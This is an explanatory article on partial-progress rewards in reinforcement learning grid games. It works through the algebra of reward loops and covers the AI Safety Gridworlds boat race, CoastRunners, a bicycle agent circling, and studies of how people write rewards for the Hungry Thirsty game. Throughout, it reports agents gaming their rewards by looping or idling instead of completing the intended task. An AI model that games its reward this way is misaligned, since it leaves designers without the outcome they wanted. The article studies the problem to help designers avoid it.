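# Rewards for partial progress in grid games and the policies agents learn from them

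## Grid games, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by giving it a numerical reward after each action. Training pushes the agent toward behaviour that collects more reward. Suppose a designer wants an agent to drive laps around a small track and rewards it each time it passes a checkpoint. The agent may learn to cross the checkpoint, back up and cross it again until time runs out, collecting plenty of reward without ever completing a lap. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a boat race with this loophole in its set of small test games.

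The designer rewarded checkpoints because finished laps are rare at the start of training, and an agent that earns no reward has nothing to learn from. Checkpoint rewards let the agent learn before it can finish a lap, but they also give it something to pursue other than finished laps. Researchers often study this trade-off on grids. Leike and colleagues chose grids because they make the learning problem very simple and leave few confounding factors in an experiment. On a small grid, researchers can also work out the best behaviour exactly and compare it with what the agent learned.

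### A grid game as a Markov decision process

A grid game takes place on a board of cells. The agent occupies one cell and on each move steps to a neighbouring one, unless a wall blocks it. A simple example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts in cell 1 and can move left or right, though a move left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which is one complete play of the game. In this first version, no other move gives a reward.

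Mathematically, such a game is a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states (here, the five cells);
- a set of actions (left and right);
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ (here always 0 or 1, though a slippery floor would make them fractions);
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the payment for that move;
- a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step of delay.

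A state is Markov if it contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. If the state is only the cell number, a rule that rewards the agent for entering a cell gives the same reward on the tenth entry as on the first. To reward only the first entry, the designer has to add information to the state, such as a marker that records whether the agent has already collected the reward.

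The agent's task is to maximise its return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight down the corridor enters cell 5 on its fourth move, so its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Taking one step back adds two moves and lowers the return to 0.9⁵ × 10, about 5.90. With γ = 1, both walks return 10, so the agent gains nothing by hurrying. Designers who do not discount often penalize each step instead. By default, the games of Leike and colleagues subtract 1 on every step, and those with a goal cell give a reward of 50 for entering it. Discounting also keeps the return finite when play never ends. A reward of 1 on every move then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

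A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. To find one, it helps to ask what each action is worth if the agent plays optimally afterwards. That quantity, q∗(s, a), satisfies the Bellman equation:

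q∗(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max q∗(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over possible next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. In the corridor, working backwards from the goal gives moving right a value of 10 in cell 4, 9 in cell 3, 8.1 in cell 2 and 7.29 in cell 1. Moving left has a lower value in every cell, so the optimal policy always goes right.

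"Optimal" refers only to the reward as the designer wrote it. A policy can be optimal in this sense and useless to the designer.

### How an agent learns from experience

An agent in training usually has no access to the transition probabilities or the reward function, so it has to act and observe the results. Most of the methods discussed below belong to two families.

Value-based methods estimate what actions are worth and then pick the best-looking one. Q-learning, the classic example, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. After a move from s to s′ by action a, with reward r, it corrects one entry:

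Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on the latest move, and the step size α sets how much of that difference to close. The agent commonly moves at random with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry, so that it also tries actions that look poor. Researchers call this ε-greedy exploration.

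The corridor table starts at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Until the agent first enters cell 5, the bracket in every update is zero, so the table doesn't change. The first success raises the entry for "right from cell 4" to 5. If the agent then walks straight to the goal again, the entry for "right from cell 3" rises to 2.25, half of 0.9 × 5. Each further straight run extends the nonzero entries one cell back, so the entry for "right from cell 1" stays at zero until the fourth success.

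Q-learning's table provably converges to q∗ with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The first condition matters in practice because training runs are finite and a mostly greedy agent may try some actions very rarely.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, for example a preference for each action in each state, with larger preferences giving larger probabilities. The agent plays an episode, and the simplest method, REINFORCE, then makes this change for every action it took:

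θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ ln π is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely. G is the return that followed the action, so larger returns increase the action's probability more. Many versions first subtract a baseline from G, such as the average return, so that actions followed by a below-average return become less likely.

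This is hill climbing, in which each update moves the policy slightly toward higher expected return. The standard guarantee is weaker than Q-learning's because it covers only convergence to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would do much better.

### When only the goal pays

A goal reward is one that the agent receives only for completing the intended task, like the 10 in cell 5. If an episode brings no reward, its return is zero, so REINFORCE changes nothing, and a Q-table that starts as all zeros stays that way. The agent keeps moving more or less at random until it succeeds by luck. This is called the sparse-reward problem.

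In the corridor, a random agent walks straight to the goal one time in 16 and takes 20 moves on average to get there. For a corridor of n cells the average is n(n − 1) moves, so 101 cells take about 10,000, which is slow but possible. Games that require a particular sequence of actions are far harder. If there are four possible moves at each step and only one sequence of 20 works, a random attempt succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion tries. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ε-greedy agents in such games wander for long periods without a signal or get stuck in familiar behaviour that earns no reward. In DoorKey, a grid game, the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door on its way to the goal, and the original version gives a reward only at the end. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) reports that conventional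 methods do much worse on this version than on one with denser rewards.

How often an agent succeeds before training seems to matter more than how sparse its reward is in principle. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a model that solves puzzles by generating video, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. After 1,000 training steps, its score on mazes rose from 66.1 to 72.9, but its score on FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots on a grid, rose only from 2.4 to 2.5. The model learns by comparing attempts within a group, so it learns nothing when all of them fail. The two puzzles also differ in other ways, but one would expect little improvement on FlowFree when so few attempts succeed.

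Counting the rewarded transitions is a poor way to judge difficulty for the same reason. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) describes a map with 101 transitions, of which 3 lead to the goal and are rewarded. Deleting up to four of the unrewarded transitions makes the reward slightly less sparse, raising the rewarded share from 3/101 to as much as 3/97. But an agent that explores at random then reaches the goal less often, because the deleted transitions helped it get to the rewarded ones.

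A designer can address the problem without changing the reward. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) uses a single demonstration to set some of the starting entries of a Q-table for FrozenLake, a grid that an agent moving at random is unlikely to cross. The agent then explores near the demonstrated route instead of everywhere. This method requires a person or program that can already do the task.

### Paying for progress

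The more common remedy is a partial reward, which the agent gets for making some progress toward the goal, whether or not it reaches it. Reward shaping is the general name for adding rewards to a task's original reward to speed up learning.

The word "shaping" comes from animal training and means reinforcing successive approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants. B. F. Skinner first used it in an article called "How to Teach Animals", according to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* (Fernandez, 2020). Fernandez used the method on a sheep that avoided people. He rewarded her for moving toward the trainer, later for standing within 3 metres, then within 1.5, and so on until she let him brush her. In the early stages, the reward was that the trainer walked away. While a given distance earned the reward, she typically came that close and no closer. A trainer deals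 with this by raising the requirement, so that the old step no longer earns the reward. But in a grid game the designer usually fixes the partial reward before training starts, so the agent keeps earning it for the halfway step.

In a modified version of the corridor, the agent also receives a reward of 1 every time it enters cell 3, from either side. Entering cell 5 still gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and all other moves still give nothing. The change helps a beginner get its first reward much sooner, because a random agent needs 6 moves on average to reach cell 3, compared with 20 to reach cell 5.

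The designer still cares only about whether the agent reaches cell 5, not about the rewards it collects at cell 3. The performance measure is the designer's own score of how well the agent did the task, and the agent never sees it. Leike and colleagues give each of their test games a visible reward function and a hidden performance function. In one game, the agent earns reward for reaching a goal cell, but a movable box is in the way. The hidden score also subtracts 5 if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner, because nobody can then push the box back.

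Leike and colleagues trained two agents on these games: Rainbow, which descends from Q-learning, and A2C, a policy-gradient method. With some tuning, both collected the visible reward quite well, but they did badly where the hidden score differed from it. Leike and colleagues grant that it can look unfair to judge an agent on something it cannot observe. They argue that designers are likely to face the same situation in real, safety-critical uses, where the reward leaves out part of what they want, and that some algorithms may still find the right behaviour.

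### Wrong optimum or unfinished learning

Leike and colleagues say there is a specification problem whenever the reward and the performance measure differ. By that definition every partial reward creates one, since it is given for something the designer does not value for its own sake. But the same policy can still be best under both. For example, an agent might collect 1 at cell 3 and go straight on to cell 5, in which case the partial reward does no harm.

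If training in the new corridor produces an agent that rarely reaches cell 5, though, the reward itself may be at fault, because the policy with the highest expected return under it does not go to cell 5. In that case, a more capable learner will find the unwanted policy more reliably, and only changing the reward or the game will help.

Alternatively, the optimal policy may go to cell 5, but the agent never learned it. The learned policy, the one that training produced, then has a lower return than the optimal one. Perhaps the agent received rewards at cell 3 early and often, and stopped trying moves that led further on. In that case, more exploration or longer training may be enough, without changing the reward.

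Writers on reward design often mention local optima and biased rewards together. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends denser rewards, such as payments based on distance to the target, where success is rare, but adds that they may introduce artificial local optima or bias the learned policy toward inferior strategies. A local optimum can trap a learner even when the right policy earns the most reward, whereas a biased reward can make a wrong policy earn the most. Either problem could leave the agent shuttling around cell 3, so telling them apart requires computing the optimal policy under the reward as written and checking whether it reaches cell 5.

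## Rewards that can be collected again and again

In the corridor with a reward of 1 for entering cell 3, an agent on cell 3 can step to cell 4 and back. The move back earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it began, so it can repeat the two moves. This is a reward loop, a sequence of moves that returns the agent to its starting state and earns reward each time. Stepping to cell 2 and back is another loop with the same reward.

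A loop does no harm if going to the goal is still worth more than repeating it. For the corridor, we can use algebra to work out when this is true.

### Looping or finishing

Let r be the partial reward and G the goal reward, and suppose there is no time limit. An agent that starts on cell 3 and loops forever collects r on its second move, its fourth, its sixth and so on. With discounting, that is worth

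γr + γ³r + γ⁵r + … = γr / (1 − γ²)

An agent that goes to the goal instead enters cell 5 on its second move, which is worth γG. Looping is therefore worth more when

r > G(1 − γ²)

With r = 1, G = 10 and γ = 0.9, looping is worth 4.74 and going to the goal is worth 9, so the optimal policy finishes. With γ = 0.99, looping is worth 49.7 and going to the goal is worth 9.9, so the optimal policy never finishes. The optimal policy changes at a γ of about 0.949. A designer may well choose γ for reasons unrelated to the task. Leike and colleagues, for example, discounted by 0.99 per step to keep their agents' value estimates from diverging.

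Looping for a while and then going to the goal is never worth more than the better of two simpler policies, looping forever and going straight to the goal. The value of k rounds of the loop followed by the goal is a weighted average of the values of those two policies, with weight 1 − γ²ᵏ on looping forever and γ²ᵏ on going straight to the goal, and an average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers. With γ = 0.99, for example, ten rounds followed by the goal are worth about 17.2, which is more than going straight there but much less than looping forever.

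When γ is close to 1, the value of a loop is roughly its average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. The corridor loop yields 0.5 per step, so its value is about 50 at γ = 0.99 and about 500 at γ = 0.999. The agent receives the goal reward only once, so the goal's value never rises above 10.

Discounting more heavily makes finishing the better choice in a short corridor, but it also shrinks the value of a distant goal. In a corridor of 23 cells with the goal in the last one, the agent needs 20 moves to reach the goal from cell 3. At γ = 0.9 the goal is then worth only 1.35 from cell 3, while the loop is still worth 4.74. No other discount factor solves the problem in this corridor. The designer would have to raise the goal reward to about 26 for even the most favourable γ to make finishing the better choice.

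Without discounting or a time limit, raising the goal reward doesn't stop an agent from collecting partial rewards forever. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give an example with four positions in a row that lead to a goal worth 100. Each move before the last has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 if the move is in the right direction. Stepping forward then gives 2 and stepping back gives −1, so each round trip adds 1. After enough round trips the agent has collected more than 100, and it could pass a million the same way. There is no optimal policy here, because one more round trip before finishing always adds 1.

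### Looping with a time limit

Designers usually cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the five-cell corridor has a limit of 100 steps and no discounting, and the agent starts in cell 1 as before. Going straight to the goal earns 11, which is 1 for passing through cell 3 and 10 for the goal. An agent that loops throughout enters cell 3 on every even-numbered step and earns 50. The agent earns the most, 59, by looping until step 98 and then walking to the goal, arriving on step 100. It collects 49 of that at cell 3 and 10 at the goal.

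Whether this last policy is a failure depends on the performance measure. It succeeds fully if the designer only cares about reaching cell 5, but if speed also matters, it is about as bad as a policy that reaches the cell can be.

The agent can time its exit, though, only if its state indicates how many steps are left. If the state is only the cell number, the agent can't distinguish move 98 from move 2. An agent that turns toward the goal at random on one in ten of its visits to cell 4 earns only about 20 on average, and the best available policy is to loop for all 100 steps. Adding a step counter to the state would therefore change the best policy from never reaching the goal to reaching it at the last moment.

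So the same rewards, 1 for partial progress and 10 for reaching the goal, can lead to success, delay or failure. A designer can predict little from their sizes without also knowing how often the agent can collect the partial reward and how much the agent discounts later rewards.

A penalty on each step may discourage looping. In the 100-step corridor, a penalty of 1 per step means that each round of the loop gains 1 and loses 2. Going straight to the goal now returns 7, while looping throughout returns −50. For a two-move loop, the penalty has to be more than half the partial reward to make each round a net loss. If the designer raises the partial reward to 3 and leaves the penalty at 1, each round has a positive net reward again.

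### The boat race

In the boat race of Leike and colleagues, the track is the eight border cells of a three-by-three square with a wall in its center. The middle cell of each side is an arrow tile. The boat starts in a corner and moves one cell at a time. It gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 on every step. The episode lasts 100 steps, with no finishing line and no reward for completing a lap.

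The designer wants the boat to go around the track as fast as possible, so the performance measure is the winding number, which is the total clockwise motion minus the total counterclockwise motion.

A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4, or 0.5 a step. The boat can also enter an arrow tile, back off it and enter it again. That loop takes two steps and collects one arrow reward, so it earns 3 − 2 = 1, also 0.5 a step. Both policies earn 50 over the whole episode, although the boat completes 12.5 laps under the first and none under the second.

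The two policies tie exactly here, whereas in the corridor one was nearly always better than the other. Discounting doesn't break the tie, because both boats receive 2 on the first step, −1 on the second, 2 on the third and so on. Changing the amounts doesn't break it either, because with an arrow reward of a and a step penalty of c, both policies earn a/2 − c per step on average.

Which policy earns more depends on the spacing of the arrows. With an arrow on every cell, a boat that kept going would earn 2 a step, while one going back and forth would still earn 0.5. With a single arrow on the whole track, each lap would lose 5, and going back and forth would be clearly better. The actual track has an arrow on every second cell, so the two policies earn exactly the same.

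The tie also makes it harder to tell a wrong optimum from unfinished learning. Driving laps and going back and forth are both optimal policies under this reward, so a designer who computed only one optimal policy might get the laps and conclude that the reward was fine. To catch the problem, the designer has to check all the optimal policies, or at least the worst of them.

More of the optimal policies are bad than good. When the boat is on an arrow, going forward and going back are equally good, since either move gives a reward of -1 and leads to a corner one step behind an arrow. All 16 policies that make a fixed choice at each of the four arrows are therefore optimal, but the boat completes laps only under the one that goes forward at all four. Under the other 15, it eventually reaches an arrow where it turns back, and it stays there for the rest of the episode. A boat that went forward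 or back with equal probability at every arrow would do better than under those 15, averaging 6.25 laps while still earning the full 50.

In the 2017 experiments, both Rainbow and A2C learned to go back and forth instead of racing. Leike and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps on each of 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was sometimes unstable. They don't explain why the agents learned to do this when laps would have earned the same reward. The count of 15 to 1 may be part of the reason, but this is only a guess, because training doesn't pick a policy at random.

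These are old agents with small networks, so the result does not show a limit on what later systems can do. But a better learner of the same kind would have no more reason to race, because it could earn at most 50 whether or not it raced. Researchers have since tried the boat race on language models, which might use what they already know about races to choose between equally rewarded policies.

### Loops outside grids

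Leike and colleagues modelled their boat race on a video game, CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training an agent to play it. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, though, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

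The agent found a lagoon away from the course where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circle to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

OpenAI also reports that the agent scored more by looping than anyone could by completing the course normally. This shows that the reward was at fault, which a comparison with human players couldn't show on its own, since people might simply be bad at hitting targets. Looping was the better policy under that reward, as in the corridor at γ = 0.99, so better training wouldn't have replaced it with finishing. In this respect the grid version is milder than the original, because it makes looping only as good as racing.

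In OpenAI's account, the points came from the targets and the crashes were a side effect. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, instead describe the agent as short-circuiting a racetrack by repeatedly crashing into obstacles. A designer who relied on this later version might add a penalty for crashing, but the agent could still circle the lagoon and collect points while crashing less.

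An older example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, to train an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article on the balancing part alone, Randløv (1998) reports that the agent's only reward was a penalty for falling. It fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance.

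Riding to the goal required more guidance. In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm say that their first experiments rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The agent received a reward for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, so it could collect more reward on every lap of a circle. When the circle is far from the goal, the bicycle gets closer for half of each lap and further away for the other half. It gains and then loses about 40 metres per lap if the radius is 20 metres, and about 100 metres if the radius is 50. A MiniGrid agent that earns a reward for each forward step can similarly collect reward by going round in circles.

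The passage doesn't establish that circling was the optimal policy. Randløv and Alstrøm say that their reward function rewarded circling, but a straight ride would also have earned something for every metre, plus whatever reward they gave for arriving. Without the amounts and the discount factor, we can't work out which was worth more. Steering a bicycle towards a particular place is also hard for a beginner, so the agent may have circled partly because it hadn't finished learning. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got an agent that balanced and rode to the goal.

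Later versions of this story change important details. In Forbes and colleagues' version, the bicycle rode in small circles near the goal and obtained infinite reward. The original circles were around the starting point and up to 100 metres across. In Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), the designer adds a reward for balancing, and the agent might then go in circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. This could happen, but it is a different mistake. A penalty for riding away from the goal removes the net reward for the original circles, but it would not stop an agent from collecting reward anywhere just by staying upright.

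The football robot is the least well documented of the well-known cases. Its designers wanted it to score goals but also rewarded it for touching the ball, and it learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate, touching it over and over. Forbes and colleagues credit the story to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Parr also tells it, and explains that the accumulated reward for touching the ball outweighed the reward for scoring. Neither retelling gives the size of the rewards or how often the robot could have scored, so the story illustrates a loop well but can't show how large a reward for touching the ball would have been safe.

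The vibration makes sense if the robot was rewarded for each touch. A loop that takes half as long yields twice as much reward per step, so one would expect an agent to shorten its loop as far as the game allows. In CoastRunners, the limit was the time the targets took to reappear. In the corridor and the boat race, the shortest loop is two moves, one away and one back.

In 1999, Ng and colleagues traced several such failures, which they called well known, to rewards that lack a particular mathematical form. They proposed potential-based shaping, in which an agent that retraces its steps loses the reward it gained on the way out.

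### Did the agent do anything wrong?

A common reaction to these examples is that the agent only did what it was rewarded for, since the designer gave the boat a reward of 3 each time it entered an arrow tile. Leike and colleagues raise this point themselves, asking how the agent is supposed to know that going back and forth is a less valid way to earn reward than driving round the track.

In the boat race, the agent can't tell from the reward that it is meant to complete laps, because the two policies earn the same amount on every step. Calling its behaviour cheating suggests that it broke a rule, but nobody gave it one. Leike and colleagues accept that the poor performance isn't the fault of the agents or their settings.

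But a looping agent isn't always doing what its reward favours. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, an agent that loops from cell 3 gives up almost half of the discounted reward it could have collected, so it fails by the standard of its own reward as well as the designer's. A calculation is therefore needed before defending an agent on the grounds that it did what it was rewarded for, and the published accounts of the bicycle and the football robot leave out the necessary numbers.

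Even where the defence holds, the designer's boat still doesn't race. Leike and colleagues point out that this kind of problem doesn't correct itself. An agent has an incentive to get better at handling difficulties that lose it reward, but it has no incentive to fix a faulty reward, so the information missing from the reward has to come from somewhere else.

Human players see the same score in CoastRunners as the agent did, but OpenAI expects that the vast majority of them would still try to complete the course, because they know what a race is. OpenAI suggests several ways to give agents this knowledge, such as having them imitate human players or training them on many similar games so that they infer what such games are usually about. The second approach could go wrong, OpenAI notes, because an agent that has learned from racing games that leaving the road does little harm might assume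 the same in a setting where it matters a great deal.

Leike and colleagues reasonably want agents to follow the spirit of an objective and not the letter, but an agent can't infer the spirit from the reward alone. Suppose a second designer wants a guard that keeps returning to cell 3 and leaves through cell 5 only when there is a good reason to. This designer might specify the same corridor, with a reward of 1 for each entry to cell 3 and 10 for the exit, and be pleased with an agent that loops. If an agent instead went straight to the exit because most corridors are for walking through, it would do what the first designer wanted but fail as a guard.

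## Rewards for being in a halfway state

In the corridor, the agent earns its partial reward for entering cell 3, so it must leave the cell before earning it again. Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the agent in cell 3, and lets the agent wait there. For an agent already in the cell, with γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 10, compared with 9 for going to the goal and 4.74 for the reward loop, so the optimal policy is to stay.

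A designer can easily write a reward for being in a halfway state, because halfway stages are often lasting conditions, such as holding a key or being close to a target. If the reward depends only on the condition, the agent collects it on every step until the condition ends.

### The Hungry Thirsty game

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced a grid game with food in one corner and water in another. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) used a version of it to study how people write rewards. On each step the agent can move, eat or drink, and walls block some of the moves. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. Eating relieves hunger for one step. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

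The performance measure is how many of an episode's 200 steps the agent spends without hunger. Drinking doesn't count toward this measure, but an agent that never drinks soon becomes unable to eat.

Booth and colleagues write a reward for this game as four numbers, one for each condition the agent can be in:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

In this notation the performance measure is [0, 0, 1, 1]. The halfway state is "hungry only", in which the agent has drunk but hasn't eaten. An agent that stands at the water and drinks on every step can stay in this state for the whole episode.

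Most designers would notice that the agent has no reason to look for food if "hungry only" earns at least as much as both of the fed conditions. The flaw in [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which one of Booth and colleagues' participants wrote, is harder to see. The worst condition has the lowest number and the best has the highest, and an agent that is neither hungry nor thirsty earns twice as much as one that is only hungry. This reward works when the food is close to the water, but when they are far apart, the optimal policy is to stay at the water.

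### Why distance matters

On the 4×4 board, the walk from water to food takes 3 steps in the easiest layouts and 9 in the hardest. The chance of finishing it without becoming thirsty is 0.9³ (about 0.73) in the easiest layouts and 0.9⁹ (about 0.39) in the hardest. An agent that becomes thirsty on the way has to turn back because it can't eat while thirsty.

Staying at the water earns 0.5 a step under this reward, so a trip is worth making only if it averages more than that. Each step spent hungry and thirsty earns 0.55 less than staying, and each step spent fed and not thirsty earns 0.5 more. A step in either of the other two conditions earns the same as staying.

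An agent that reaches the food can eat until it becomes thirsty, which takes 10 steps on average. If thirst arrives just after the last of those meals, 9 of the steps are fed and not thirsty, for a gain of 4.5. The agent then walks back thirsty. Multiplying the 4.5 by the chance of arriving, and counting the thirsty steps on both successful and abandoned trips, gives the following averages (without discounting, and ignoring the end of the episode):

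| Steps from water to food | Chance of arriving without thirst | Gain from eating | Cost of thirsty steps | Net gain over staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 3.28 | 1.64 | +1.64 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 2.66 | 2.48 | +0.18 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 1.74 | 3.71 | −1.96 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 4.93 | −4.10 |

On a 6×6 board, the easiest distance is 5 steps and the hardest is 16. A longer walk reduces the agent's reward because the agent reaches the food less often and spends more steps thirsty on the way back. With these four numbers, the optimal policy changes from fetching food to staying at the water when the distance passes about 5 steps.

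The reward does not depend on distance, so a designer who tests it on a layout with food and water close together will see an agent that behaves well. The same four reward values produce bad behavior on another layout of the same game.

Removing the reward for "hungry only" isn't always enough to make the agent leave the water. Under [−5, 0, 3.25, 5], staying at the water earns nothing, but each step spent hungry and thirsty gives −5. With the food 9 steps away, a trip gains about 19 from eating and loses about 34 to thirst, so the optimal policy is still to stay. A large penalty for thirst keeps the agent at the water much as a reward for quenched thirst does.

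Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, trained agents on this reward and on [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5], which differs only in the value for "hungry only". They used Q-learning and two closely related algorithms, each with many settings. Agents trained on the first reward were fed for an average of 31.6 steps per episode, compared with 1.2 for agents trained on the second. Under an optimal policy, the agent is fed for about 96 steps in a layout with food and water in adjacent corners. The results for the first reward had a standard deviation of 43, larger than their mean, so some agents must have eaten often while many hardly ate. This spread would be expected if the reward works in some layouts and fails in others, although some agents may not have finished learning.

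The same mistake can arise when the reward values are learned rather than chosen by a person. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a grid game in which the agent should water tomatoes, with a true reward only for the first visit to each tomato. One training method learned a reward from comparisons between pairs of episodes. In many of the pairs, the better episode was the one that visited more cells with tomatoes, so the method learned to reward every entry to such a cell. The resulting policy remained at a single tomato. The comparisons were correct, but they were consistent with both a reward for being at tomatoes and a reward for watering them.

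### Thirty experts write a reward

Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to train the best agent they could for Hungry Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose the four reward numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. They talked aloud as they worked, trained at least three agents, and submitted their best combination. Each participant received $40, plus another $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6×6 board, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4×4 board.

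Booth and colleagues judged each submitted reward by its approximately optimal policy in each layout, not by the agent the participant had trained. They found this policy with value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values nearly stop changing. They did the same for the reward [0, 0, 1, 1] and ran both policies for 100 episodes. The submitted reward was valid for a layout if its policy kept the agent fed for as many steps as the policy for [0, 0, 1, 1].

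In the easy layouts, with food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid (83%). In the hardest layouts, with food and water as far apart as possible, 14 of the 30 were valid (47%): 10 of 18 on the small board and 4 of 12 on the large one. A lower rate on the large board is expected from the arithmetic, since the longest walk there is 16 steps, but the two groups were small and made up of different people.

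Some invalid rewards may have failed for a reason other than keeping the agent at the water. Value iteration used each participant's own discount factor, and a low one can make distant food not worth fetching, whatever the four reward values are.

The participants didn't need partial rewards, because every algorithm on offer could learn the game from [0, 0, 1, 1]. Yet 97% of the participants added something to that reward, perhaps out of habit. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Someone who expects a plain goal reward to be too sparse may never try it.

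The study covers one game, and 29 of its 30 "experts" were students, including 7 undergraduates. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. An hour is also short for this kind of work, so the 47% isn't a reliable estimate of how often professional teams get rewards right.

The bonus may also have affected the result, because it depended on how much the trained agents ate, not on whether the reward was valid in every layout. When the food is 9 steps away, even a perfect agent is fed for less than a quarter of the episode, so a participant could give up the hardest layouts and lose little of the bonus. Still, the task was to write a reward that worked wherever the food and water were, and about half of the participants failed to do this on a board of 16 or 36 cells.

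### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

Booth and colleagues also analysed what the participants said and found that most of them (83%) chose rewards by comparing how good the conditions were. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, as the best condition, and −1 to being both, as the worst. This participant also considered being not thirsty better than being not hungry, and chose the rewards [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0].

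Booth and colleagues report that the optimal policy under this reward is to drink forever. An agent at the water earns 0.3 a step at no risk. If it leaves for the food, each step it spends both hungry and thirsty earns it 1.3 less than staying would. When the food is 9 steps away, an average trip earns about 6.6 less than staying. At 3 steps, the gains and losses nearly cancel, so the better choice depends on details such as whether the agent can finish a meal on the step when it becomes thirsty.

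The participant's ranking of the four conditions is reasonable, but rewards that follow it can still rank the policies wrongly. The agent maximises the total reward over the episode, and 200 steps in a fairly good condition can add up to more than a few steps in the best one plus the steps it spends walking while thirsty between them.

Only 30% of the participants said anything that took into account how these rewards add up. One realised that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty would count against the agent on its way back to the water. Another said that a positive reward for "hungry only" was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of searching for food. Yet this was the participant who wrote [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives a reward of 0.5 for "hungry only". The participant may have thought 0.5 was safely smaller than 1.0 without working out how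 often the agent would receive each.

Knox (2024), in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives an example in which a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 if it crashes. The crash has the lowest reward of any step, as it should, but a car that crashes after four good steps still totals 3, while a car that stays parked gets 0. Knox and his colleagues checked nine published rewards for self-driving cars, and seven of them gave a higher total for crashing halfway through a drive than for staying parked. Researchers designed these rewards, so students aren't the only people who make this kind of mistake.

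Knox asks whether the word "reward" is part of the problem, which is plausible but untested. In ordinary speech, a reward is a judgment that somebody did well, and a person who thinks of it that way will naturally give some reward to an agent that has just found water.

### Helping people see the sum

In a 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The participants saw 12 recorded episodes, ranked from best to worst. With no other help, they chose the reward that trains better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than guessing.

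In other rounds, participants also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the ranking. The score is based on whether the reward gives a higher return to the better episode in each pair. When there are no ties, it is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. Participants chose correctly 93% of the time with the score, and 95% when they also saw a chart comparing the rankings.

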